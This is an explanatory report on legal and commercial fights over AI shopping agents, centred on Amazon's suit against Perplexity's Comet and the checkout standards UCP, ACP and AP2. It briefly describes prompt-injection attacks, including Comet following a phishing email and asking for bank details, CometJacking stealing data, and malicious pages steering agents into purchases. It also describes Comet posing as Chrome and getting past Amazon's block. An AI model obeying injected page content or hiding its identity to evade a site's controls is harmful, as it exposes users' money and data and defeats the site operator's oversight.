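Providers also have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. ChatGPT's agent signed its requests when Fayolle and colleagues tested it, but one of Cloudflare's checks still left it waiting indefinitely. Manus identified itself and was blocked, while agents that looked like ordinary browsers finished their tasks. As long as sites treat declared agents worse than disguised ones, signing will mostly help sites block agents from companies that identify them honestly.

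## Can Amazon shut out AI shopping agents?

Perplexity had the same reason as other agent makers not to label its traffic. Amazon had said a label would let it block the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Perplexity refused to add one, and Amazon sued. Amazon lost in the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and hacking law. By late September 2026, Amazon had rewritten its complaint and blocked a second agent, Meta's Muse.

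### From a warning to a lawsuit

The two companies first clashed in November 2024, when Perplexity was buying from Amazon through accounts it managed. According to Kaba's letter for Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. They never did. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet was shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome.

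Amazon's complaint says that when Amazon contacted Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, he denied that Comet was "agentic", although Perplexity was marketing it that way (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On August 19 Amazon put up a barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Travel agencies had needed about three days to get past Ryanair's stronger Shield.

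Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and again on September 29. Kaba's letter of October 31 gave him until 5 p.m. on November 3 to comply. Perplexity called the demand "bullying", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), and Amazon sued on November 4. Most of this chronology comes from Amazon's side, but the later court arguments were not about whether Amazon had objected or Perplexity had carried on.

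Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's computer-access law, but not for breach of contract. It probably made this choice because of *Power Ventures*, in which a company also used customers' accounts with their consent and continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and meeting a technical block. Kaba quoted the decision's warning that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse a company whose permission the platform has withdrawn.

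### The injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the Northern District of California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that a customer's permission to Perplexity did not count as permission from Amazon, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Dallas court had taken a similar view of BoardFirst and its passengers. Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from using any account to give its agent access.

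The order was due to take effect on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit paused it before then, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit then kept the order on hold during the appeal, so no court has stopped Comet from shopping on Amazon.

Amazon told the appeals court that Comet was "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). At the June hearing, one judge seemed more worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old hacking law to AI, according to Riley (2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

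### Who was visiting Amazon?

The three judges threw out the injunction on August 4. Chesney had concentrated on whether Perplexity had authorization, but Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, first asked whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. He took the definition from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court had said that access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

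In the court's account, only the customer's browser exchanges messages with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the assistant and send back instructions. The judges relied on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and found its description consistent with how both companies had characterised the system, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

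Amazon could still argue that Perplexity accessed its computers through the assistant. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The legal definition it cited covers individuals, companies and other organisations, but not software. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," Smith wrote in a passage that McCarthy quotes.

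That alone does not clear Perplexity, because the definition includes companies, and a company that uses a tool to enter a server has still entered it. The court therefore also had to decide who was using the assistant. It decided that the customer was, since she had set the task and her browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court held that these acts "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

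This is the most debatable step. Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for navigating the store, and the customer may not be watching. Amazon argued that servers that direct an agent through a customer's account can't be passive. Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, but Safari doesn't decide which product to buy. The judges did not choose between the two descriptions.

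The court was also cautious because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, and under the rule of lenity courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who switched on the assistant might be guilty of helping it. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. This is a little surprising, because the California statute defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer, and also covers people who cause someone else's access. A company whose servers send a browser instructions on where to click arguably does both. The court said the statute still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the customer.

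### How the court got around *Power Ventures*

*Power Ventures* bound the three judges, so they had to distinguish it. They noted that the earlier court had focused mostly on authorization and had assumed that Power was accessing Facebook's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the earlier court had not needed to ask who was accessing them, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

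*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision, was more helpful to Perplexity. BrandTotal made a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the court found that the extension was not communicating with Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit conceded that Comet's assistant does more than passively collect data, but thought it was closer to the extension than to Power, because neither BrandTotal's nor Perplexity's own servers contacted the platform.

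The distinction is workable but has an odd effect. Power and Perplexity offered quite similar programs that acted in customers' accounts at the customers' request. Under the ruling, the difference in their liability depends on which machine sends the message, and a company can change that by redesigning its product.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the loss the CFAA requires, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. They also allowed for a different result if an agent's maker had more control over it, or if the maker's servers contacted the website directly.

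Cases where the agent acts more autonomously could be just as difficult. A customer who asks an agent for a charger today is fairly clearly the one shopping. If she tells it to keep her house stocked with detergent, it might place an order six weeks later while she is asleep. She gave the instruction, but it is less natural to say that she entered Amazon's computers that night.

The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users, and the law professor Eric Goldman asked where this leaves customers. The court held that customers are the ones accessing Amazon, which makes them the obvious defendants if the access breaks a rule. Amazon has little reason to sue people who buy things from it. Suspending their accounts would be quicker, but Amazon would lose their orders.

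On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the district court.

### Perplexity's servers and the amended complaint

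On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says Perplexity told the judges something its own servers contradicted. Perplexity's most important statement in the appeal was that none of its computers ever accessed Amazon's servers. If that is false, the August ruling loses its main factual basis, and Comet starts to look like Power's service. The ruling only assessed Amazon's chances on an early record, so the district court can reach a different conclusion on better evidence.

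Amazon's case will depend partly on which pages it can prove Perplexity's servers requested. If they fetched only public product pages, as Perplexity's search service might, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* would probably protect Perplexity. Requests for a customer's order history or checkout page would be far more damaging. Amazon may also have to explain why it accepted the other description during the appeal. Perhaps it found the evidence later.

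Constantin reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law. Perplexity knows Amazon's terms, since Kaba's letter told it about them, and similar knowledge was enough to bind Bright Data to X's terms. But Perplexity can now reply that its customers, not Perplexity, use the site. The server evidence could help Amazon here too, because direct contact between the servers would weaken that reply. The Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024 might also weaken it, although Perplexity could argue that any promise it made then covered only those accounts.

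Amazon could avoid the problem by suing for interference with its contracts with customers, as X did against Bright Data. Its Conditions of Use include terms for AI agents, and Amazon says these terms require agents to identify themselves. If a customer breaks the terms by using Comet, and Perplexity knowingly causes the breach, it would not matter whose servers sent the request.

Even with a stronger claim, Amazon would need better evidence of harm to get a new preliminary injunction. Chesney had accepted that Amazon faced irreparable harm, but the Ninth Circuit found the evidence weak. It thought a customer who got a poor price through the assistant would blame the assistant she had chosen to use, and that a poor price was a more abstract injury to Amazon's reputation than a customer receiving the wrong product. The Dallas court that ruled against BoardFirst required less proof of harm,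 but its decision does not bind judges in California.

The Ninth Circuit also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Some of that reasoning relied on the view that Perplexity had probably not broken the law, so a good contract claim would weaken it. The judges' doubts about the harm do not depend on which law Amazon uses.

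### The block on Muse

Amazon had meanwhile asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's remote agent. Meta refused, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20. People who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon added that customers had agreed to those conditions.

Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. It also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and accused Muse of scraping account data. According to Constantin, Meta did not respond to requests for comment from three news outlets. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage where the agent can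 use them without seeing them.

Both companies could be right about the credentials. Under Meta's design, the agent can't read the password, which should make it harder for a malicious web page to trick the agent into revealing it. The page might still trick the agent into using the password to buy something. The password is also still on Meta's systems, which is what Amazon objects to, so customers have to trust Meta's security as well as Amazon's.

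Amazon recognised Muse without Meta's cooperation. This was probably easier than recognising Comet, because remote agents can usually be identified by their internet addresses. TechSpot reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Muse's design also makes it more vulnerable in court. The browser that contacts Amazon runs on Meta's machines, so Meta can't simply reuse Perplexity's defence. It could argue that customers operate those machines remotely, much as the cable company's subscribers operated its video recorders. But *Power Ventures*, which Meta won when it was called Facebook, would support Amazon.

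### The case for letting Amazon decide

Amazon's strongest argument is that it didn't consent to Perplexity's agent. It runs the store and told Perplexity clearly and repeatedly to stay out, and a customer usually can't bring an uninvited business partner onto someone else's premises. In its petition to the full court, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), Amazon said the August ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". Goldman, who is wary of letting websites add more contractual barriers, still asked why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clearly expressed wish.

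Some evidence supports the security argument. Kaba cited a 2025 security audit in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, opened the malicious site and asked its user for her bank details. He also cited an attack called CometJacking, in which one click could turn the assistant into a tool for stealing data. He added that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

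The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of cyber-risk limited. Neither of the reported attacks depended on Amazon's store, and software makers often fix such flaws once researchers publish them. But if a hijacked agent places an order, Amazon may have to handle the refund. If Amazon knew that an agent was involved, it could ask for an extra confirmation before sending an expensive laptop to a new address.

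Agents can also cause trouble for advertisers. Sellers often pay for each click on a sponsored product, so they could pay for clicks by a program that advertising can't influence. Someone could also use agents to run up a competitor's advertising bill. Amazon could more easily exclude these clicks from its charges if the agents identified themselves as agents.

Its complaint about service quality is weaker. Amazon says Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, but customers can notice that and stop using it. Amazon has a better point about mistakes customers can't see, such as product information that Comet leaves out.

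Most of these arguments support making an agent identify itself. They give much less support to keeping it out once it has.

### The case for letting users decide

Perplexity's basic position was that customers may choose the software they shop with. In its opening brief, it argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology that their own users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

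The point about criminal law is the most persuasive. If a website could make using an unwelcome browser unauthorized access just by sending a letter, any site could do the same for ad blockers or screen readers for blind users. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge people for using these tools, but developers would still have to worry about being sued. EFF, which advises programmers, said after the ruling that this risk comes up often in its work, even with people who only build tools for others. It accused large companies of using the CFAA to bully newcomers.

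The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research. For example, ProPublica's reporters used an automated shopper to investigate Amazon's rankings, and Amazon would probably have refused permission if they had asked.

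These arguments work less well against a contract claim. Breaking a shop's terms is not a crime, and a court can limit the shop's damages to the harm it proves. The competition argument still applies, because a contract can keep out a rival as effectively as a hacking law can. The Italian authority's objection to Ryanair's restrictions did not depend on whether Ryanair imposed them through contracts or through Shield.

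SCC Online lists briefs in the appeal from civil-liberties organisations and from trade groups in industries that have had similar disputes: the National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and an alliance of newspaper and magazine publishers.

### How much does advertising explain?

Amazon denied Perplexity's claim that Amazon cares more about advertising than security, and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Amazon earns $68 billion a year in advertising revenue, so it would lose $680 million for every 1% of that revenue that agents took away. Even a small loss would reduce its profits far more than the cost of tracking and blocking Comet. The net loss could be smaller, because Amazon would still earn money on products that agents bought, and some customers might buy more if shopping took less effort.

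The size of the business shows that Amazon has a motive, but its treatment of agents that identify themselves is better evidence of how much that motive matters. The OpenAI programs that Amazon turns away in its robots.txt file identify themselves and don't log in to anyone's account, so the complaints about disguise and passwords don't apply to them. Amazon may have other reasons, such as not wanting OpenAI to collect its data. Modern Retail quotes Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps shops prepare for AI agents, as saying that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet, not its "back end".

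That explanation fits the evidence better than security alone, and it covers more than advertising. If a customer starts every purchase by asking Muse or Comet, the agent could one day order from Walmart instead. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, and a court deciding whether Perplexity broke a contract would not normally ask why Amazon wanted the term. A better test of Amazon's motives would be whether it admits an agent that identifies itself and handles passwords safely but still skips the ads.

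## On what terms do platforms let AI agents in?

Amazon blocks Meta's agent from its store, but both companies are co-developers of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), according to its documentation. UCP is a Google-led standard for AI agents that buy from online shops. Amazon can help develop UCP without having to sell through it, because each shop decides which parts to use. Amazon's own AI shopping tools could also use the standard to buy from other shops.

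At the end of 2026, an agent can buy from a shop in two main ways. If the shop has adopted a standard such as UCP, the agent can exchange messages with the shop's computers. It can also use the shop's ordinary website as a customer would and pay with a credential made for agents, unless the shop blocks it.

### How an agent buys through a checkout standard

The UCP documentation includes a sample order for a $265.50 suitcase. To buy it, an agent first fetches a file that the shop publishes at a standard web address. The file lists what the shop lets agents do, such as search the catalogue, fill a basket or check out, and which payment methods it takes. The agent sends the address of a similar file about itself with every request. The shop compares the two files and uses only the functions that appear in both.

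The agent then sends the item, the quantity, and the customer's name, email and delivery address. The shop replies with the delivery options and the total, or with an error if the suitcase has sold out. Google tells sellers that it doesn't screen out foreign addresses, so the shop has to reject any it can't deliver to. Amounts are written in whole cents, so the suitcase's price appears as 26550. PPC Land notes that the specification allows no tolerance for rounding.

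A digital wallet, such as Google Pay, holds the customer's card and gives the agent a payment token, a code that stands in for the card. The agent passes the token to the shop, whose payment company charges it. The agent never handles the card number, and the shop must not send the token back.

The shop is the merchant of record, meaning the customer buys from it and it is financially liable for the sale. The shop also sends the agent updates on delivery and refunds. Kiwi.com did almost the opposite with Southwest's tickets.

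Any party can stop the purchase. The shop can omit checkout from its file, block a particular agent or reject the order. The wallet can refuse to issue a token, the payment company can decline it, and the customer can refuse the total. A shop that wants more control can show its own checkout page inside the agent's app, much as Ryanair does with its window on travel agencies' sites.

The main alternative to UCP is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published in September 2025. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now also lists Meta as a creator, and describes parts similar to UCP's for baskets, checkout and payment tokens. The ACP website says "merchants decide which agents to accept". It also says a shop's products don't appear in an AI service automatically, because each AI company handles its own sign-ups. So the shop and the AI company must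 both agree before a customer can buy through the AI service.

### Signed requests and linked accounts

On paper, UCP is more open than ACP. According to its documentation, it allows "permissionless onboarding", which means an agent can deal with a shop that doesn't know the agent's maker. The agent signs its requests, as it would under Web Bot Auth, and the shop gets the public key from the agent's file. The same file can be used for both UCP and Web Bot Auth.

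A shop can also use methods that must be arranged in advance, such as secret codes issued to chosen partners. If large shops insist on those methods, UCP will work more like a set of private contracts that use the same format.

UCP could still give agent makers a better reason to sign requests. An agent that identifies itself while browsing may get blocked, as Manus did in tests, while one that signs a UCP request may get to place an order. How much this matters depends on how many shops take UCP orders. In September 2026, Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* said the tools for connecting a shop through Google seller accounts were visible only to pilot merchants in the United States. Signing requests during ordinary browsing is also far from universal, though ChatGPT's agent does it.

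An agent sometimes also needs access to the customer's account, for member prices or a saved wishlist. UCP handles this through OAuth, a common system for sharing access without sharing a password. The customer logs in with the shop, which gives the agent a token that allows certain actions, such as checking out. The shop can cancel the token without changing the customer's password.

This would address Amazon's complaint that Muse appeared to store customers' credentials. It would also let Amazon block each agent individually, which Perplexity was trying to avoid when it refused to label Comet's traffic.

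### Payment credentials made for agents

An ordinary card number works at almost any shop until the card expires, so it is risky to give one to a program vulnerable to prompt injection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which shops can add to UCP, ties the customer's permission to one particular basket.

With AP2, the shop signs the contents and total of the basket before the customer pays. Once she agrees, the agent's software produces two signed documents, called mandates. The shop checks the first, which contains a hash of the checkout, a short string calculated from its details. The payment company checks the second, which authorises the payment. If someone changed the price of the suitcase to $365.50, the hash would no longer match. The permission therefore covers only one shop, one basket and one amount, and both sides have evidence of what the customer accepted.

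ACP's tokens are narrow too. Eco's *ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) Explained*, a page from a payments vendor, describes tokens limited to a particular merchant.

OpenAI took a different approach on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the customer adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then approves them with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI keeps a record of each approval, and the customer keeps her card's rewards and its protection in disputes.

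The token has a card number, so a shop can accept it without joining anything. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as working with businesses' existing systems, as long as their websites don't block agents by accident and their fraud checks recognise honest purchases. OpenAI has published a guide to letting its agents through firewalls and is working with several fraud-detection firms to reduce wrongly declined orders.

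A security check for every purchase protects the customer but requires her to be present. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods. A customer might allow an agent to spend $60 a month on household goods until the end of the year, so it could order detergent while she is asleep.

Such limits cap the loss from a mistake but don't prevent mistakes. A malicious page could still trick the agent into spending the $60 on the wrong detergent. A category limit could also allow unintended purchases if it went by type of shop, as card companies' categories usually do, since a supermarket may sell televisions. And a $60 limit on each payment doesn't restrict total spending, because an agent could make ten payments of $59. AP2's one-basket permission avoids these problems but gives up most of the convenience.

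### Which companies let agents browse, log in or pay?

United has the clearest policy of any large airline. On November 11, 2026, it added a ban on AI agents to its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. According to Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, passengers may not use an AI agent to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. The definition covers software that acts for a passenger "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so the ban applies even if the passenger approves each purchase with Face ID.

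The definition also includes software that only searches for flights, and Schlappig warns that it could affect tools that look for seats bookable with frequent-flyer miles. United's website terms are more precise. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that search engines may index public pages, but AI agents need written permission. The terms also bar "grounding", in which an AI system bases its answers on a site's data. Under that wording, Google could list a United page in search results but not use it to answer a question in Gemini, its AI assistant.

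United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons for the ban. Sharing passwords with an assistant can expose personal data, agents can make purchases or spend miles by mistake, and some of their actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to confirm that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

The check-in rule is a good reason to keep agents from checking passengers in, but it has little to do with searching for a flight or buying a ticket that the passenger has approved. The password argument is broader, but it doesn't apply to an agent that never logs in. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also said that the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*. Unlike the other two reasons, this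 one fits the whole ban. In the 1980s United was itself an intermediary between other airlines and their customers, as the owner of the Apollo reservation system.

United is also extending the restriction to travel agencies and aggregators, so an agent can't avoid it by booking through a site that already has access to United's fares. Cross reports that United reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the ban. Like Nike with its shoes, United could do this without suing anyone. But a traveller who loses a ticket shortly before a flight is much worse off than someone who loses a pair of shoes. United may also find it hard to tell a local agent from the passenger.

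Other airlines have similar worries. Aviation Week reported a warning to the industry that hotels gave up too much power to online travel agencies decades ago in return for short-term sales. Despite that history, hotels now seem more willing than airlines to open up to AI agents. Hilton and Marriott appear among UCP's co-developers, and the documentation lists 50 endorsing companies, including six hotel groups but no airlines or ticket sellers.

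Ticket sellers have instead made separate deals with AI companies. *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* (Chambers, 2026), a post by a ticketing consultant, lists several with dates. They mostly concern "discovery", meaning that the AI service helps a fan find an event.

| Company | Position on AI agents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SeatGeek | Event discovery through Google's AI search, then an app in ChatGPT | December 2025, March 2026 |
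| StubHub | Event discovery in ChatGPT, then a launch on Claude | December 2025, April 2026 |
| Ticketmaster | Event discovery in Gemini | August 2026 |
| Shopify, Walmart, Etsy and Target | Co-develop UCP for shopping | 2026 |
| Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com | Co-develop UCP for hotel bookings, with detailed specifications still to come | 2026 |
| Amazon | Requires agents to identify themselves, and blocks Muse | September 2026 |
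| United | Bans agents that lack its written permission | November 2026 |

The platforms in the table are more willing to let agents find things than to let them pay. This makes sense for a ticket seller, because an agent that recommends a concert brings in a customer, while one that can also check out looks much like the bots the seller is trying to stop.

Exclusive deals don't seem to be common so far. StubHub works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and SeatGeek works with both Google and OpenAI. Stripe and Meta are each involved in both checkout standards. Airlines spent years treating online travel agencies as unwelcome intermediaries. Three such agencies, Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com, are now helping to decide how AI agents will reach hotels, and those agents could take over the comparison shopping that brings travellers to their sites.

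### Why did OpenAI give up its first checkout?

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at selling things inside ChatGPT, was much closer to approved access than Wallet is. It launched with ACP on September 29, 2025, and let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. According to Eco, OpenAI then added about a dozen brands that use Shopify, whose software runs many online shops.

Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) says that OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had redesigned how users find and compare products. On November 10 it launched Business Hub, where companies can manage their listings in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) presented this as a shift from selling products to helping people discover them. Three days later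 OpenAI launched Wallet and returned to completing purchases.

The most likely reason for the retreat is that too few sellers had joined. A shop had to apply and connect its systems before ChatGPT could sell its products, so most searches would have turned up products the customer couldn't buy in the chat. A dozen brands is a tiny selection for a service that now has 1.2 billion weekly users. Customers may also have preferred to pay on a shop's own site. Either problem would have given other sellers less reason to join.

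Instant Checkout included only shops that had signed up, whereas Wallet lets an agent try to buy from any shop that hasn't blocked it. This gives OpenAI's users many more places to shop, but it brings back the conflict that approved access was meant to avoid. Constantin reports that, besides Amazon and United, the banks Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking agents.

Google has kept both methods. It says its "agentic checkout" buys on a merchant's own website at the customer's direction, while UCP lets the customer buy inside Google's search and Gemini. Even though agentic checkout uses merchants' own websites, it began with a short list of merchants. PPC Land reports that it started in November 2025 with Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify sellers.

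Adoption is still early, whichever method an agent uses. Wallet started with US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, and in August 2026 EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* described the number of people shopping through agents as small. The long list of companies endorsing UCP mostly shows that they want to be ready if that number grows.

OpenAI isn't taking a share of Wallet purchases for now, according to CNBC. Shops can therefore accept its agents cheaply, and OpenAI has no commission to tempt it to steer customers towards one seller. Neither advantage is guaranteed to last. Airlines that paid booking fees to reservation systems, and hotels that pay commissions to travel agencies, have found that an intermediary can become expensive once customers depend on it.

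### Searching for the cheapest charger

Suppose an agent can buy from three partner shops, which sell the same charger for $24, $25 and $27 including delivery. A fourth, much larger shop sells it for $19 but isn't a partner. The agent reports that the cheapest charger costs $24. Every price it found is correct, but the customer pays 26% more than she needed to.

Her loss depends on how often the missing shop is cheapest. If it has the best price in three out of ten searches, by an average of $5, people who rely on the agent lose an average of $1.50 per search. They would hardly notice, since they don't see the $19 offer. The partner shops also have less reason to cut their prices when the agent can't compare them with their largest competitor.

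The agent could reduce the problem by naming the large shops it could not check. A customer who knew one was missing could look there herself in a minute. This works less well if she has told the agent to keep buying detergent for a year without asking her, because she is no longer comparing shops.

A large seller may have good commercial reasons not to sell through AI agents. EMARKETER suggests that smaller shops may welcome agents that bring in sales, even if the agents also push shops to keep undercutting one another on price. Lower prices are a large part of why customers use agents. Amazon needs the extra sales less than smaller shops do and has more advertising revenue to lose.

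Platforms reply that access with their consent is safer and more accurate, and much of this is true. Under UCP, the price, stock and delivery date come from the shop, so the agent doesn't have to work them out from a web page. This would mostly resolve Amazon's complaint that agents often get prices and delivery dates wrong. The shop also gets the customer's real email address, which Ryanair often didn't get from travel agencies. The agent doesn't need the customer's password or card number, and AP2 provides a signed record in case she and the shop disagree about what she ordered.

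But a more accurate price for the $24 charger doesn't help the customer find the $19 one. Consent improves the agent's information about shops that join, but she overpays because the agent can't see the others. A fairer comparison would be between an agent limited to partner shops and one that buys from partners where it can and reads other shops' public pages where it can't. The second agent would make some mistakes on the public pages, but it would at least tell her that another shop seemed to sell the charger for $19.

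Joining might also bring back some of the selling that agents let customers skip. UCP's developers plan to add loyalty benefits and modules that let shops offer personalised recommendations and upsells. A shop can already see which agent is asking, because the agent sends the address of its file with each request. The signed total doesn't show whether another customer would have got a lower one. Airlines gained a similar ability with NDC. An agent could ignore a recommendation for a more expensive suitcase, but would find it harder to notice that the shop had quoted its user $265.50 and somebody else $240.

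## Where does the comparison with AI agents hold, and where does it break?

Amazon says AI agents should follow the rules that other intermediaries already follow. In its statement on Comet, it cited food-delivery apps that take orders for restaurants, services that deliver from stores, and online travel agencies that book airline tickets. It said these intermediaries work openly and respect a business's decision on whether to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon made the same argument about Meta's Muse in September 2026.

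That is a fair description of how many of these disputes ended. Kiwi.com accepted a ban on selling Southwest's flights, and most of the big online travel agencies signed contracts with Ryanair. But it doesn't fit how the disputes started, because Kiwi.com and many of the agencies selling Ryanair's flights had done so for years without permission. Delivery apps did much the same. The FTC alleged that Grubhub, a food-delivery company, had listed as many as 325,000 restaurants without their permission, more than half of those on its service.

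According to the FTC, Grubhub did this to grow, because people are more likely to use an app that seems to offer more restaurants. OpenAI's Instant Checkout instead waited for shops to join, so its users never had much to buy.

### Did Amazon ask the shops it buys from?

Amazon has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' websites. A customer searching on Amazon may see a product that Amazon doesn't sell. If she taps a button and confirms the address, total and card on Amazon's checkout page, Amazon's software places the order on the other company's site. That company receives her name and address and handles delivery and returns.

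Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) describes how Angie Chua, who had kept her stationery brand off Amazon since 2016, found out in December 2025 that Amazon was offering her products. She noticed odd orders from an email address at buyforme.amazon, many for products that were out of stock or discontinued. Amazon's listing for one of her stickers showed a pair of pants. Chua then ran a survey and heard from 145 brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. She had publicised the issue in a viral video, so her survey can't show how common the problem was. Amazon replied that it was testing the programme and that any business could opt out by email.

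In March 2026 Amazon began accepting product lists from shops that wanted to take part. Amazon said the wider programme already covered over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and that its agent could buy tens of millions of those products. Amazon would have struggled to reach that size by inviting shops one at a time.

Orders from Buy for Me do carry Amazon's name, and Amazon says it promptly removes shops that object. Amazon's practice therefore supports a weaker rule than its statement does: an agent should identify itself and leave when told to, but it doesn't need permission in advance. Comet and Muse broke this rule too, since Comet identified itself as Chrome and both Perplexity and Meta stayed after Amazon asked them to leave.

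### Delivery apps and restaurants

California chose the stricter rule for restaurants. The California Legislature's *Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020* (2020), which took effect in January 2021, bars a delivery app from arranging delivery from a restaurant unless the restaurant has expressly agreed to let the app take orders and deliver meals.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Food delivery platforms* (2020), delivery apps often charged restaurants a commission of up to 30%, and some restaurants refused to sign up. Some apps listed them anyway and sent drivers to order the food. If the food arrived late or cold, the restaurant's reputation suffered. The FTC later alleged that Grubhub's drivers had ordered dishes the restaurants didn't serve, and that Grubhub's payment cards were sometimes declined after the kitchen had cooked the meal.

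Two trade groups for internet companies objected that struggling restaurants would disappear from the apps until they had signed a contract. The committee answered that one-line emails could be enough, and that the apps would have about three months to collect them. A California restaurant has to send an email to join a delivery app, unlike Chua, who had to send one to leave Amazon's programme.

An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped apps from posting a restaurant's menu without consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on free speech and copyright grounds, and lawmakers dropped that part, so the Act restricts who may take orders but still lets apps show menus. The FTC's settlement with Grubhub went further. It required the company to stop listing restaurants that hadn't agreed, because the listings had misled diners into thinking the restaurants were partners.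 Grubhub also had to pay $25 million for this and other conduct, nearly all of it for customer refunds.

An AI agent that orders dinner from a restaurant's own website would avoid most of these problems. It reads the current menu, pays with the customer's card and can use the restaurant's own drivers. Still, the Act defines a delivery app broadly, as an online business that submits customers' orders to multiple restaurants and arranges delivery. A court could conceivably apply that definition to the maker of an agent.

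### Bank customers and their data

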